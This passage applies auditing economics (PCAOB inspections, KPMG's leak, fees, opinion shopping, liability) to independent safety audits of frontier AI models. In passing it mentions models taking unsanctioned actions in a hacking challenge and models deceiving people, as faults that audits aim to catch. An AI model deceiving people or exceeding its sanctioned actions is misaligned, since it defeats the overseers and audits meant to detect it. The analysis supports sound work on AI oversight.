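The PCAOB began inspecting almost every large American audit firm at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of uninspected firms to compare them with. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux looked abroad for one. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some countries refused to let its inspectors in, so he could compare auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. The auditors it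 could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The possibility of an inspection may have been enough to change how auditors worked, although countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways too.

An auditor of a large American company must give an opinion on its internal controls as well as on its accounts. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *Do PCAOB inspections improve the quality of internal control audits?* (2017) compared audit firms by how many deficiencies inspectors had found in their work on controls. Firms with more deficiencies went on to issue more adverse opinions on controls to clients whose accounts for the same period contained errors. Those clients probably did have weak controls, so the firms seem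 to have become better at catching real faults rather than merely quicker to issue adverse opinions.

DeFond and Lennox also found that audit fees rose after inspectors reported more deficiencies and auditors came under pressure to do better work. They attribute the increase to the cost of correcting the work.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would choose

In both Gujarat and the United States, re-checks push auditors to do every job well only if the auditors don't know which jobs will be checked. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in earlier inspections, and improving its results had become a priority. It learned about planned inspections in advance from a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information with him when he left to join the firm. Another PCAOB employee, who was hoping for a job at KPMG, later passed on more.

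In *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data and Cheating on Training Exams* (2019), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found that senior staff at KPMG had used the stolen information to alter past audit work before inspectors saw it. At the time, American auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling the audit file, so a team that learned of an inspection within that period could still correct the file.

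An audit firm that knows which files inspectors will open can improve only those, so its inspection results get better while most of its audits stay the same. The leak also shows that people who re-check audits can come to depend on the firms they check. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the colleges in Gujarat might similarly have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had run longer.

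### What a re-check of an AI safety audit would need

A second team could check an AI safety audit by reviewing the first auditor's records, as the PCAOB does, or by testing the model again, as in the Gujarat experiment's re-checks. In a review, the team would read the first auditor's transcripts, tools and notes, and look for tests that were too short or findings left out of the report. It would need no further access to the model. But to learn how the model would have behaved in a test that the first auditor never ran, the team would have to test the model itself.

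A re-check of an AI audit would need the same version of the model. In Gujarat, the colleges could visit a plant about 10 days after the auditor and compare readings, but a developer may have retrained its model or changed its safeguards by then. The developer would have to keep a copy of the model the auditor tested, with the same instructions, tools and safeguard settings. The second team could then work after the model's release, so a re-check needn't shorten the first auditor's test window. A fault found after release would be too late to prevent it, but would still count against the auditor.

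The second team would also need at least the same access as the first. For example, OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a second team couldn't read it and failed to reproduce one of METR's findings, nobody could tell whether METR had been wrong. A team with better access might also find a fault that the first could not have found. Both teams' reports would therefore have to record exactly what access the developer provided.

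Keeping the selection secret is harder than in Gujarat. The second team can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so the developer would learn of the re-check and might warn the auditor. If the developer hands over its copy of the model and the auditor hands over its complete files before anyone draws the sample, neither can improve its work after learning of the re-check. A third party would have to hold the files and draw the sample.

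There are also far fewer AI safety audits to sample. Duflo and colleagues could score each auditor on many readings from several plants. If six developers each commissioned one audit a year, re-checking 20% of the audits would cover about one a year, and most auditors would go years without a re-check. Re-checking a random fifth of the tests within every audit would be better. For an evaluation of 1,000 runs at $10 each, repeating a fifth would cost $2,000 in computing, though the staff time to set up the tests and read the results would cost much more.

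A disagreement between the teams wouldn't always mean that the first had been careless. An honest auditor who ran AISI's hacking challenge only 10 times could easily have seen no unsanctioned action. Whoever judges the first auditor should therefore check how many runs it made and how it interpreted them before taking back its fee. For the same reason, a second team that makes only 10 runs and finds nothing hasn't confirmed much.

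Few organisations could serve as the second team for AI audits. Gujarat had engineering colleges that could measure pollution and didn't compete with the auditors, but most people who can repeat a difficult AI evaluation work for other evaluators or for the developers. Evaluators who re-check one another might be lenient with a colleague who will soon check them, or harsh on a rival. A government institute such as AISI is less exposed to that problem, but its staff may still hope to work for the companies or evaluators they check, as PCAOB staff did.

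Even occasional re-checks could make a large difference to an auditor that has little else to fear. In the invented example of an auditor's effort, when a missed fault had a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor did no testing unless it had more than $74 million at stake. Suppose a second team has a 20% chance of re-checking each part of an audit, and finds 80% of the faults the first auditor missed in the parts it re-checks. The chance that a missed fault is discovered then rises to about 20%, and the auditor starts testing once it has about $18 million at stake. Re-checks can have this effect only if the results reach somebody who can withhold the auditor's fee or bar it from future work.

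## Fees and accuracy when the audited company pays

Auditors in Gujarat got their higher fee from a central pool, so the experiment can't show what happens when a client pays its own auditor more. Financial auditing offers much more evidence on that, because listed companies generally choose and pay their auditors, and many countries make them disclose the fee. According to *Audit Fees* (2025), which summarises data on more than 6,600 companies, the average American audit fee reached a record $3.26 million in 2024, up 9% in a year. It is hard to tell whether that money made audits more accurate.

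### What a fee contains

An auditor's fee may include extra profit on top of the minimum it would accept:

fee = cost of the work + expected loss from a wrong report + extra profit

More work raises the chance of finding a fault (d), while extra profit can lower the chance of reporting it (r). A large expected loss often means the client is risky, and risky clients tend to have worse accounts whoever audits them. Three hypothetical clients could pay the same fee for very different audits.

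| Client | Work ($ millions) | Expected loss ($ millions) | Extra profit ($ millions) | Fee ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated business | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Likely to be sued | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Generous payer | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Raw fees also depend heavily on the type of company paying. PwC's average fee is $5.5 million, which probably reflects the size of its clients more than its accuracy. Finance companies pay the highest average fees, at $4.1 million, but life sciences companies pay the most relative to revenue. A study that compared only fees and errors would largely be measuring differences between types of companies.

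Researchers get around this either by measuring the auditor's hours directly or by predicting each fee from the client's characteristics and studying the difference between the predicted and actual fees.

Researchers still need a measure of audit quality, and many use accruals, the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as profit from a sale on credit. Managers have some freedom in estimating accruals, so researchers predict a normal level from the company's finances and treat the rest, called abnormal or discretionary accruals, as a sign that managers may have manipulated profits. The measure is noisy because an unusual but honest company will also have abnormal accruals.

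### Hours worked

The clearest evidence that more work improves audits comes from Greece. *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) examined the hours auditors spent on 9,738 audits between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up just enough to avoid reporting a loss.

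The mistakes that short audits let through mostly made profits look better, which is what managers usually want. If they were all honest mistakes, they should have gone in both directions. Auditors may spend longer on clients whose accounts look suspicious, which would make long audits look less effective than they are. Caramanis and Lennox found the same result when they allowed for audit length and the accounts to influence each other.

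After Italy adopted international accounting standards, auditors worked more hours at the same hourly rate, according to *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours and the Effectiveness to Constrain Earnings Management?* More hours were again associated with smaller abnormal accruals. The higher fees paid for extra work that the new rules had made necessary.

Higher audit fees don't always lead to more work. When Greece introduced new corporate governance rules, audit fees rose but hours did not. *Mandatory Corporate Governance Rules and Auditor Behavior* suggests that auditors may have been charging for greater risk. Auditors also became more independent in their opinions after the change, so r may have improved even though they didn't work more hours. The new rules are a more likely cause of this independence than the higher fees.

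### Unusually high and unusually low fees

Few countries publish audit hours, so most studies have only the fee. Choi, Kim and Zang (2010), in *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?*, predicted the audit fees of American companies from about 20 characteristics, including size, debt, foreign operations and recent losses. Their model explained about 81% of the variation in fees. They called the part of each fee that the model did not predict the abnormal fee. They cite an earlier estimate that the energy company Enron paid two and a half times its normal audit fee in 2000, the year before it collapsed.

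Across all 9,815 company-years from 2000 to 2003, Choi and colleagues found no significant link between abnormal fees and the size of discretionary accruals. But when they separated companies that paid more than predicted from those that paid less, they found that discretionary accruals grew with the excess fee among those that paid more. The researchers interpret this as a sign that auditors depend on their most profitable clients and tolerate more manipulation by them.

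The effect was fairly small. A company in the middle of the overpaying group paid about 37% more than predicted. The estimated extra discretionary accruals that would go with this were about 0.9% of the company's assets, compared with an average of about 12%. The evidence also weakened with controls for how much each company's sales and cash flow varied, which reduced the sample to 7,061. A result that strong would then have occurred by chance about 7% of the time if there were no real effect.

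Audit quality looked worse when overpayment persisted. Discretionary accruals averaged 13.6% of assets at companies that overpaid by a lot two years in a row, compared with 11.1% at companies whose overpayment shrank in the second year. This fits the dependence explanation, since an auditor loses more if a client that keeps overpaying leaves. But a company whose accounts are hard to audit would also pay high fees year after year.

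Among companies that paid less than predicted, discretionary accruals were estimated to grow as fees fell further below normal, at a slightly steeper rate than they grew with overpayment. If that pattern is real, audits are best when the fee is near normal. The evidence for it is weak, because the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant, and a plot of average accruals showed no clear trend below the normal fee.

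By contrast, Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor (2012) found in *Abnormal Audit Fees and Restatements* that companies with higher abnormal fees were less likely to restate their accounts later. They studied the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and accounted for the quality of each company's internal controls. They think restatements often follow audits in which the auditor did too little work or underestimated the risk.

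The two studies used different measures of quality and covered different periods. Choi and colleagues stopped at 2003 because a new duty to audit internal controls pushed fees up starting in 2004. In the later period, a high fee may have been more likely to reflect extra work.

### What Korean audit hours add

South Korea has required listed companies to disclose both audit fees and audit hours since 2003, so researchers there can check how much of an unusual fee reflects an unusual amount of work. Lee and Choi (2023), in *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality*, found that the link between high fees and poor accounts disappeared when they included hours in the predicted fee, but returned when they accounted for the hourly rate instead. Poor accounts probably make auditors work longer, which makes the audit cost more. The extra hours came from partners and senior staff, which is consistent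 with auditors sending experienced people to difficult clients.

*Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (Behrend, Khan and colleagues, 2020), which also accounted for audit hours, found no link between unusually high fees and poor quality in data from 2003 to 2012. But companies that paid unusually low fees had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which can be another sign of manipulation.

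Low fees were associated with worse audit quality even when auditors worked long hours. Behrend and colleagues suggest that an audit firm under pressure to cut its price may send less experienced people, who can record as many hours as experts but notice less. The researchers couldn't test this because Korean companies didn't yet disclose who had worked the hours. Another possible explanation is that managers who bargain hardest over the audit fee are also the most inclined to manipulate profits.

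Korean auditors faced little risk of lawsuits. Behrend and colleagues cite an index of litigation risk on which Korea scores 3.61 and the United States scores 15. A client who pays generously should find it especially easy to buy leniency in Korea, because the auditor has less to fear if a wrong report comes to light. Yet they found no link for high fees, which is some evidence that such fees don't generally make auditors dependent on their clients.

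Auditors may still become dependent on a client's fees when few outsiders monitor the company. *The conditional effects of abnormal audit fees on audit quality* found that high fees in Korea went with lower audit quality mainly at companies with low stock returns, no analyst coverage or little influence from institutional investors. The study treats this as a sign of dependence on the client. But struggling companies may also need more audit work, which would raise their fees for a different reason.

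### Telling more work from more dependence

Both effects can operate in the same audit. Suppose a larger fee pays for better testing, which raises d from 50% to 60%, but also makes the client more valuable to the auditor, which lowers r from 80% to 70%. Audit quality then rises from 40% to 42%. If r falls to 60% instead, quality drops to 36%, even though the auditor finds more faults. A study that pools audits where quality rose with audits where it fell could easily find no average effect.

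Several observations would help separate them.

| What to observe | If the fee buys more work | If the fee buys leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and experience of staff | Rise with the fee | Stay about the same |
| Faults in the auditor's own files | More of them, and the report includes them | The report leaves some out |
| The same fee from someone other than the client | Improves the audit as much | No longer causes leniency |

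An experiment that randomly assigned both the size of the fee and who pays it would need many audits. To detect an increase in Q from 40% to 50% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 385 audits of faulty systems in each group. Financial auditing has enough clients for such an experiment, but too few companies build the most capable AI models.

For now, the evidence on hours is more convincing than the evidence that generous fees corrupt auditors. The Korean results also suggest that very low fees harm audits in a way that extra hours don't fix. But all these studies observe fees that clients and auditors negotiated, so none shows what would happen if someone gave an auditor more money.

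### Choosing the auditor for its opinion

Clients can also influence an audit by choosing who does it. An unfavourable audit opinion, such as a warning that a company may not survive the year, can depress the company's share price and make it harder to raise money. Some companies therefore practise opinion shopping, which means looking for an auditor who will give a more favourable opinion.

Clive Lennox argued in a British study in 2000 that comparing a company's audit opinions before and after it changes auditors is the wrong way to judge whether the change helped. American researchers had for years thought that changing auditors to get a better opinion was futile, because the new auditor's opinion was generally no better. Suppose a troubled company has a 90% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 70% chance from another. If it switches, it will probably still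 get an unfavourable opinion, so the comparison would suggest that switching achieved nothing, although it cut the risk by 20 percentage points.

Lennox instead estimated how likely each company was to receive an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. He found that British companies tended to choose the option with the lower risk. He also showed that leaving out companies that kept their auditors, as earlier researchers had done, would have hidden this result.

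Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to US data from 1996 to 1998, covering 828 dismissals of auditors and 18,445 decisions to keep them. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. The sample contained 1,321 unfavourable opinions, so even if each of those 140 dismissals had prevented one more, switching auditors would have prevented only about one in ten unfavourable opinions. This estimate excludes companies that kept an auditor because it was lenient, and auditors who softened an opinion to avoid dismissal.

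The dismissals that Lennox attributes to opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals. A company may wait until it can guess its auditor's opinion, or it may wait so that the next auditor has less time to find problems. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, were less likely to approve these dismissals. When a committee disapproved, its independent members were more likely to leave. They may have resigned in protest, or managers may have removed them.

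American companies did this despite fairly strict disclosure rules. They had to promptly report any change of auditor and any disagreements with the old auditor over the previous two years, while British companies didn't even have to notify the stock exchange of a change. Disclosure may have made shopping harder, but it didn't end it.

The method infers motives from statistical predictions, and an auditor who issues fewer warnings may simply be right more often. But later evidence suggests that opinion shopping reduces accuracy. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research linking the practice to lower audit quality and more reporting failures among more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies shopped successfully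 by changing audit firms, but found no sign that they did so by changing partners within a firm.

A change of auditor is a poor warning sign by itself. According to PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), about 3% of companies a year made a major restatement between 2005 and 2024. Just under 30% of those restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, although only 11% of companies change auditors in a typical year. This implies a restatement rate of roughly 8% after a change and 2% otherwise. Some of these companies may have been shopping for a more lenient auditor, but the same pattern would appear if diligent new auditors were finding their predecessors' mistakes.

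### How competition can raise spending and lower accuracy

Shopping can damage audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer with a faulty model can pay several auditors for a confidential first look, and each has a 60% chance of finding and reporting the fault, independently of the others. The developer commissions a public report from the first auditor that finds nothing. The fault reaches the public only if every auditor it tries finds it, so with n auditors the effective audit quality is

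Qⁿ

| Auditors the developer can try | Faults reported if Q is 60% | Faults reported if Q is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% |

If each audit costs $1 million, a developer with a faulty model and three possible auditors will spend about $2 million on average, twice what it would spend if only one auditor were available. Yet the public would learn of only 22% of faults, compared with 60% with one auditor. Enough funding to raise Q, each auditor's chance of finding a fault, to 80% would help, but the public would still learn of fewer faults than if the developer had to use a single auditor with a Q of 60%.

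In practice, auditors' misses aren't independent. If a fault is obvious, every auditor will find it, and shopping for an auditor won't help the developer. Shopping also gets sound companies past false alarms, which is its most defensible use. The same arithmetic applies when a developer negotiates with one auditor over which tests to include, because the developer can try different scopes until one avoids the fault.

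Competition also changes how auditors behave once they have a client. A client that can easily switch auditors can more credibly threaten to dismiss a strict one. But competition also reduces the profit on each client, so the auditor has less to lose. If a client worth $4 million has a 10% chance of leaving over an unwelcome finding, reporting it costs the auditor $0.4 million on average. With more rivals, the client might be worth only $1 million but have a 60% chance of leaving, so reporting would cost $0.6 million on average. Other numbers would give the opposite result, so theory alone can't settle whether competition makes auditors more lenient.

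*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* used Lennox's method and found some evidence that companies successfully shopped for clean opinions on their internal controls, mainly in competitive audit markets. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, shopping was more likely when competition was high and the dismissal came late in the reporting period.

### The warning from credit ratings

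Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors rely on the ratings, but the borrowers or banks that issue the debt usually pay for them. In the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that this arrangement contributed directly to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate the packages. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency.

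In his account, an agency that refused to inflate ratings would have lost market share at once, while penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. Government approval didn't prevent inflated ratings. He expects licensed AI auditors to behave similarly, meeting the minimum standard and competing on speed and cost. Some customers might prefer a lenient auditor, because others would bear part of the harm from an AI failure.

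The example shows how shopping could work in a market with official oversight, but it can't measure the effect. Agencies could also have made honest mistakes about the loans, and Scholl doesn't separate the effect of who paid from the effect of competition.

Random assignment would stop issuers from choosing a lenient agency. Scholl objects that in AI it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. Gujarat's reform suggests a partial answer. Auditors there couldn't compete for plants, but they earned more when re-checks showed their readings were accurate. A regulator could similarly give more assignments to auditors who do well in re-checks.

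### AI audits that companies already pay for

Employers in New York City who use automated tools to screen job candidates must get a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

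A second auditor with the same data could easily re-check this arithmetic, so an employer gains little by looking for a lenient auditor. It has more to gain from its choice of data, or from arguing that its tool falls outside the law. Job applicants also can't learn from the published ratios whether the tool is unfair in a way the audit doesn't measure, for instance to people with disabilities, so an audit can report accurate numbers and still miss a serious fault.

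The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the law, which include assessing and reducing risks to society from its service. They give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. The company publishes the audit report and its response, but can leave out confidential information.

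Judging whether a platform has done enough about risks to society takes far more discretion than calculating a selection rate. This discretion gives a company more reason to care who its auditor is and makes it harder for a second auditor to prove the first one wrong.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, including EU platform audits, aircraft certification and company accounts. Drawing on the auditing literature, the paper describes idealised types of auditor. Auditors chosen by the audited company are lenient because they want the company to hire them again. Auditors appointed by a public body have reason to do good work to win the next appointment, but public tendering makes them less flexible. The paper doesn't measure how effective any of the regimes are, so its comparison can't show whether platform audits are accurate.

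They did find that public bodies tend to be more involved in audits when risks are severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, compliance is costly to verify and a few companies dominate the market. In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. In radio equipment security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

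Frontier AI audits are closer to the platform audits than to New York's bias audits, because there are few developers and no agreed set of tests. New York's rules cover many employers, and the auditors all calculate the same ratios. The small number of qualified auditors limits how much a frontier AI developer can shop around, but the developer can still negotiate the scope of the audit.

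## Liability for a wrong report

A developer can reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, and the threat of damages is supposed to discourage leniency. In the model of the auditor's effort, damages are part of X, the auditor's exposure, so they lead to more testing.

However, an auditor can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers use "judgment-proof" for someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such people take too little care. If a missed fault causes harm H and a court can reach assets W, liability adds only the smaller of the two to X. Once H exceeds W, the risk of a worse disaster doesn't make the auditor test any harder. For this reason, the auditor's wealth is central to Ronald Dye's 1993 model of auditing.

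### When the harm exceeds the auditor's wealth

A non-profit auditor with $50 million in assets that misses a fault causing $10 billion of harm can lose at most 0.5% of that amount. Suppose the detection curve and the 30% chance of a fault are the same as before, a missed fault has a 5% chance of causing the disaster, and a court would certainly hold the auditor responsible. The first dollar of testing then reduces the expected harm by $135 but reduces the auditor's expected loss by only about 68 cents. Because that is less than the dollar spent, an auditor with nothing else to lose does no testing.

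| Assets a court can reach ($ millions) | Share of the harm | Spent on testing ($ millions) | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.30 | 23% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.99 | 57% |
| 500 | 5% | 1.91 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 4.91 | 89% |

More funding can help here even if the auditor never spends most of it. A donor who adds $50 million to the non-profit's reserves raises detection from zero to 23%, because the auditor has more to lose. A flat fee, which otherwise doesn't affect testing, has a similar effect if the auditor keeps it in reserve instead of paying it out to its owners. But a donor who could make sure that the auditor spent the money on testing would get 57% detection for only $1 million. The staff of a non-profit also don't own its reserves, so they might fear losing their jobs more than losing the money.

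### Insurance can weaken or extend the threat

Insurance changes how much of the loss the auditor bears. Suppose the auditor with $500 million buys cover for all but $50 million of its liability. If the premium doesn't depend on how much the auditor tests, the auditor has only $50 million at stake and stops testing. If the insurer monitors the testing and cuts the premium by the amount each test saves in expected claims, the auditor still finds 77% of faults.

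Insurance priced this way would also make a small auditor more careful. With $450 million of cover, the non-profit with $50 million would test as thoroughly as the auditor with $500 million. The lowest fee it could accept would rise from $0.75 million to about $3.7 million, of which $1.9 million would pay for testing and $1.6 million for the premium. The higher fee would pay for the better audit, but without the insurance the auditor would have no reason to do one. Shavell noted that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy full cover, since they would pay to insure losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A law or a client would therefore have to require the insurance.

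Insurers can price cover this way only if they can estimate the risk. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) describes how British insurers lost that ability. Open claims against the six largest audit firms rose from three in 1983 to 627 in 1993, and the average of the three largest claims rose from £38.9 million to £487 million. Past claims no longer helped insurers predict future ones, and insurers became unwilling to cover auditors, especially the largest firms. AI auditors have almost no claims history that insurers could use to estimate the risk.

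### What happened when liability changed

American states differ in whether people other than the client can sue an auditor for negligence, and in how courts divide damages among several defendants. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors of distressed clients from states with stricter liability were more likely to warn that the client might not survive. They also found that after California (in 1992) and New Jersey (in 1995) sharply restricted auditors' liability to third parties, such warnings became significantly less common for clients in those states, compared with clients elsewhere.

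The comparison with other states makes it unlikely that a national change caused the drop. But some of the lost warnings may have been false alarms, so fewer warnings don't necessarily mean worse audits.

Britain has allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships since 2001, which makes it possible to test the effect of partners' personal liability. In an ordinary partnership, every partner's personal wealth is at risk if a lawsuit exhausts the firm's assets, but in a limited liability partnership, only the negligent partners' personal wealth is. For example, if a limited liability partnership with $50 million in assets loses a $150 million lawsuit, the partners who weren't negligent don't have to help cover the remaining $100 million.

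Lennox and Li compared 38 audit firms that switched to limited liability with 57 that didn't, using 392,987 audits from 1999 to 2008. They found no significant change in how often auditors qualified their opinions, in clients' abnormal accruals or in audit fees. Partners had less reason to monitor their colleagues but more reason to take care over their own audits, because doing so now protected their savings, and these two effects may have cancelled out. Partners' personal wealth is also at risk only when a lawsuit is big enough to bankrupt the firm, so the switch may have changed their expected losses very little. Lennox and Li controlled for stable differences between firms, but the firms chose whether and when to switch, so other changes at the same time could have affected the results.

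Audit Reform Lab's *Reward for failure* argues that limited liability and weak regulation give British auditors little reason to put scepticism ahead of good relations with clients. Lennox and Li found evidence against blaming limited liability partnerships, but they didn't test the effect of weak regulation.

Chinese law used to let audit firms protect the personal assets of even negligent partners. In *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism*, Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) studied 5,007 audits of listed companies from 2000 to 2004. Auditors in unlimited partnerships were more likely to qualify their opinions than auditors in limited companies, and the difference came from warnings about distressed clients. Firth and colleagues consider this clearer evidence about liability than a comparison with American limited partnerships, where negligent partners can still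 lose their own assets.

*Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) found fraud more likely among clients of the limited companies, possibly because firms that accept unlimited liability have better clients. Those firms may also be more cautious to begin with. This second problem is smaller in evidence from a later reform in China, where firms had no choice. From 2010, China required all its audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which removed the cap on what negligent auditors could lose. *Legal liability, government intervention, and auditor behavior*, by He, Pan and Tian, found that auditors then issued more qualified opinions, allowed less manipulation of earnings and charged higher fees. Other changes in China during those years could have contributed. The higher fees fit Simunic's fee equation, in which greater liability raises both the price of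 an audit and the effort put into it.

The British and Chinese results are compatible if audit quality depends mostly on whether the people who do an audit can lose their own money. The British reform left negligent partners personally liable, whereas the Chinese reform extended personal liability to partners whom the law had protected. People who test AI models are mostly employees of companies, non-profits or governments, so a wrong report is unlikely to cost them their savings.

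### Defensive reports and unwanted clients

An auditor can also reduce its liability by hedging its report. Suppose the auditor with $500 million at stake adds enough caveats to halve the chance that a court holds it responsible. It then has less reason to test, and detection falls from 77% to 63%. Many caveats in AI evaluations are accurate because the tests do leave gaps, but liability also gives auditors a reason to add caveats that protect them without informing the reader.

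Auditors can also protect themselves by issuing more warnings. Fargher and Jiang, in *Changes in the audit environment and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions*, found that auditors warned more often that clients might not survive after the corporate collapses of 2000 to 2002, which had brought more lawsuits, more expensive insurance and closer scrutiny. The increase could reflect better detection or just more caution. Blay, Moon and Paterson (2016), in *There's No Place Like Home*, studied how the rate of warnings in an auditor's home state affects its opinions. More warnings came with more false alarms but no fewer missed failures.

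Heavy liability may also make auditors avoid the clients whose audits matter most. Lennox and Li found that after British audit firms became limited liability partnerships, the share of their clients that were publicly traded rose by about 0.6 percentage points, and the share of audit fees from such clients rose by 2.7 points. Auditing these companies carries a greater risk of lawsuits because many more people rely on their accounts. Lennox and Li also cite an estimate that a court award of €200–400 million could put one of Britain's four largest audit firms out of business, and that €30–40 million could close a smaller one. A modest-sized AI evaluator might refuse to audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt it.

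Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection, or "safe harbors", for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This would keep careful auditors in the market, but it works only if the established practices are good.

### The breast-implant certifier

Litigation against the German company TÜV Rheinland shows how uncertain an auditor's liability can be, even after a serious failure. TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP collapsed. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP's implants, and many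 sued TÜV Rheinland, which was still solvent.

In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a product may break the rules. The court left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. German courts rejected the claim that had led to the ruling. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. The highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

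Eleven years passed between the discovery of the fraud and the Paris ruling. An auditor that discounts future losses by 5% a year would value a payment due in 11 years at only 58% of its amount. A duty that begins when the auditor sees warning signs may also discourage it from looking for them. If an AI auditor had to investigate deception only after seeing a model deceive someone, a short test could protect the auditor from liability better than a long one, because it would be less likely to reveal deception.

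### Who can sue an AI auditor

No court appears to have decided whether an AI auditor owes damages for missing a fault. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain about a clean report unless the missed fault costs it money. Consulting contracts commonly cap damages and state that only the client may rely on the report. If damages are capped at the auditor's fee of $1 million, the developer can recover no more than that, even if the auditor has $500 million. Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluators, so outsiders can't tell how common these caps are in AI audits.

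A liability cap in the audit contract doesn't necessarily bind customers, investors or injured strangers, but they first have to show that the auditor owed them a duty. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, one of the two states where limits on third-party claims made financial auditors issue fewer warnings. A California court might apply the same limits to AI auditors. But the California rule arose from investors' financial losses, and courts often treat physical injuries differently.

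Healey and Smith (2026) warn in *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews* that British auditors who agree to assess a client's survival over a longer period than usual may take on duties to third parties. An AI evaluator could face a similar risk if it tailored a report to a hospital or an insurer. That risk would give it more reason to be accurate, or a reason to refuse the work.

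### Protection for certified developers

Some reformers want to use liability to persuade developers to accept audits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described such a system in 2023, and Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a similar one. The government would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers that volunteered and passed would get some protection from lawsuits.

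Protecting audited developers from liability can itself put pressure on the verifier to be lenient. A developer whose model has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion in damages would value complete immunity at up to $500 million, while a developer that knew its model was sound would gain almost nothing. The developers with the riskiest models would therefore be willing to pay the most for a lenient audit.

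California's SB 813 began with a version of this idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a draft of the bill would have protected developers and users of a certified model from claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company sees that its certified self-driving software has serious safety problems but deploys it anyway, and a car running it kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards.

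The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the presumption was later removed too. The dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) suggest that the January 2026 amendments removed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Audits are voluntary, and breaking a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verification organisations. It must consider whether an organisation refuses payment terms that depend on its assessment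 results, which would seem to rule out a bounty from the developer.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that designated organisations would be competent and credible.

Supporters of licensed verification argue that AI changes too fast for ordinary government agencies to keep up with. They say independent experts could update their methods quickly while the government kept control of the licences. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, adds that licensed verifiers could "insulate the facts" from political decisions about what to do with them.

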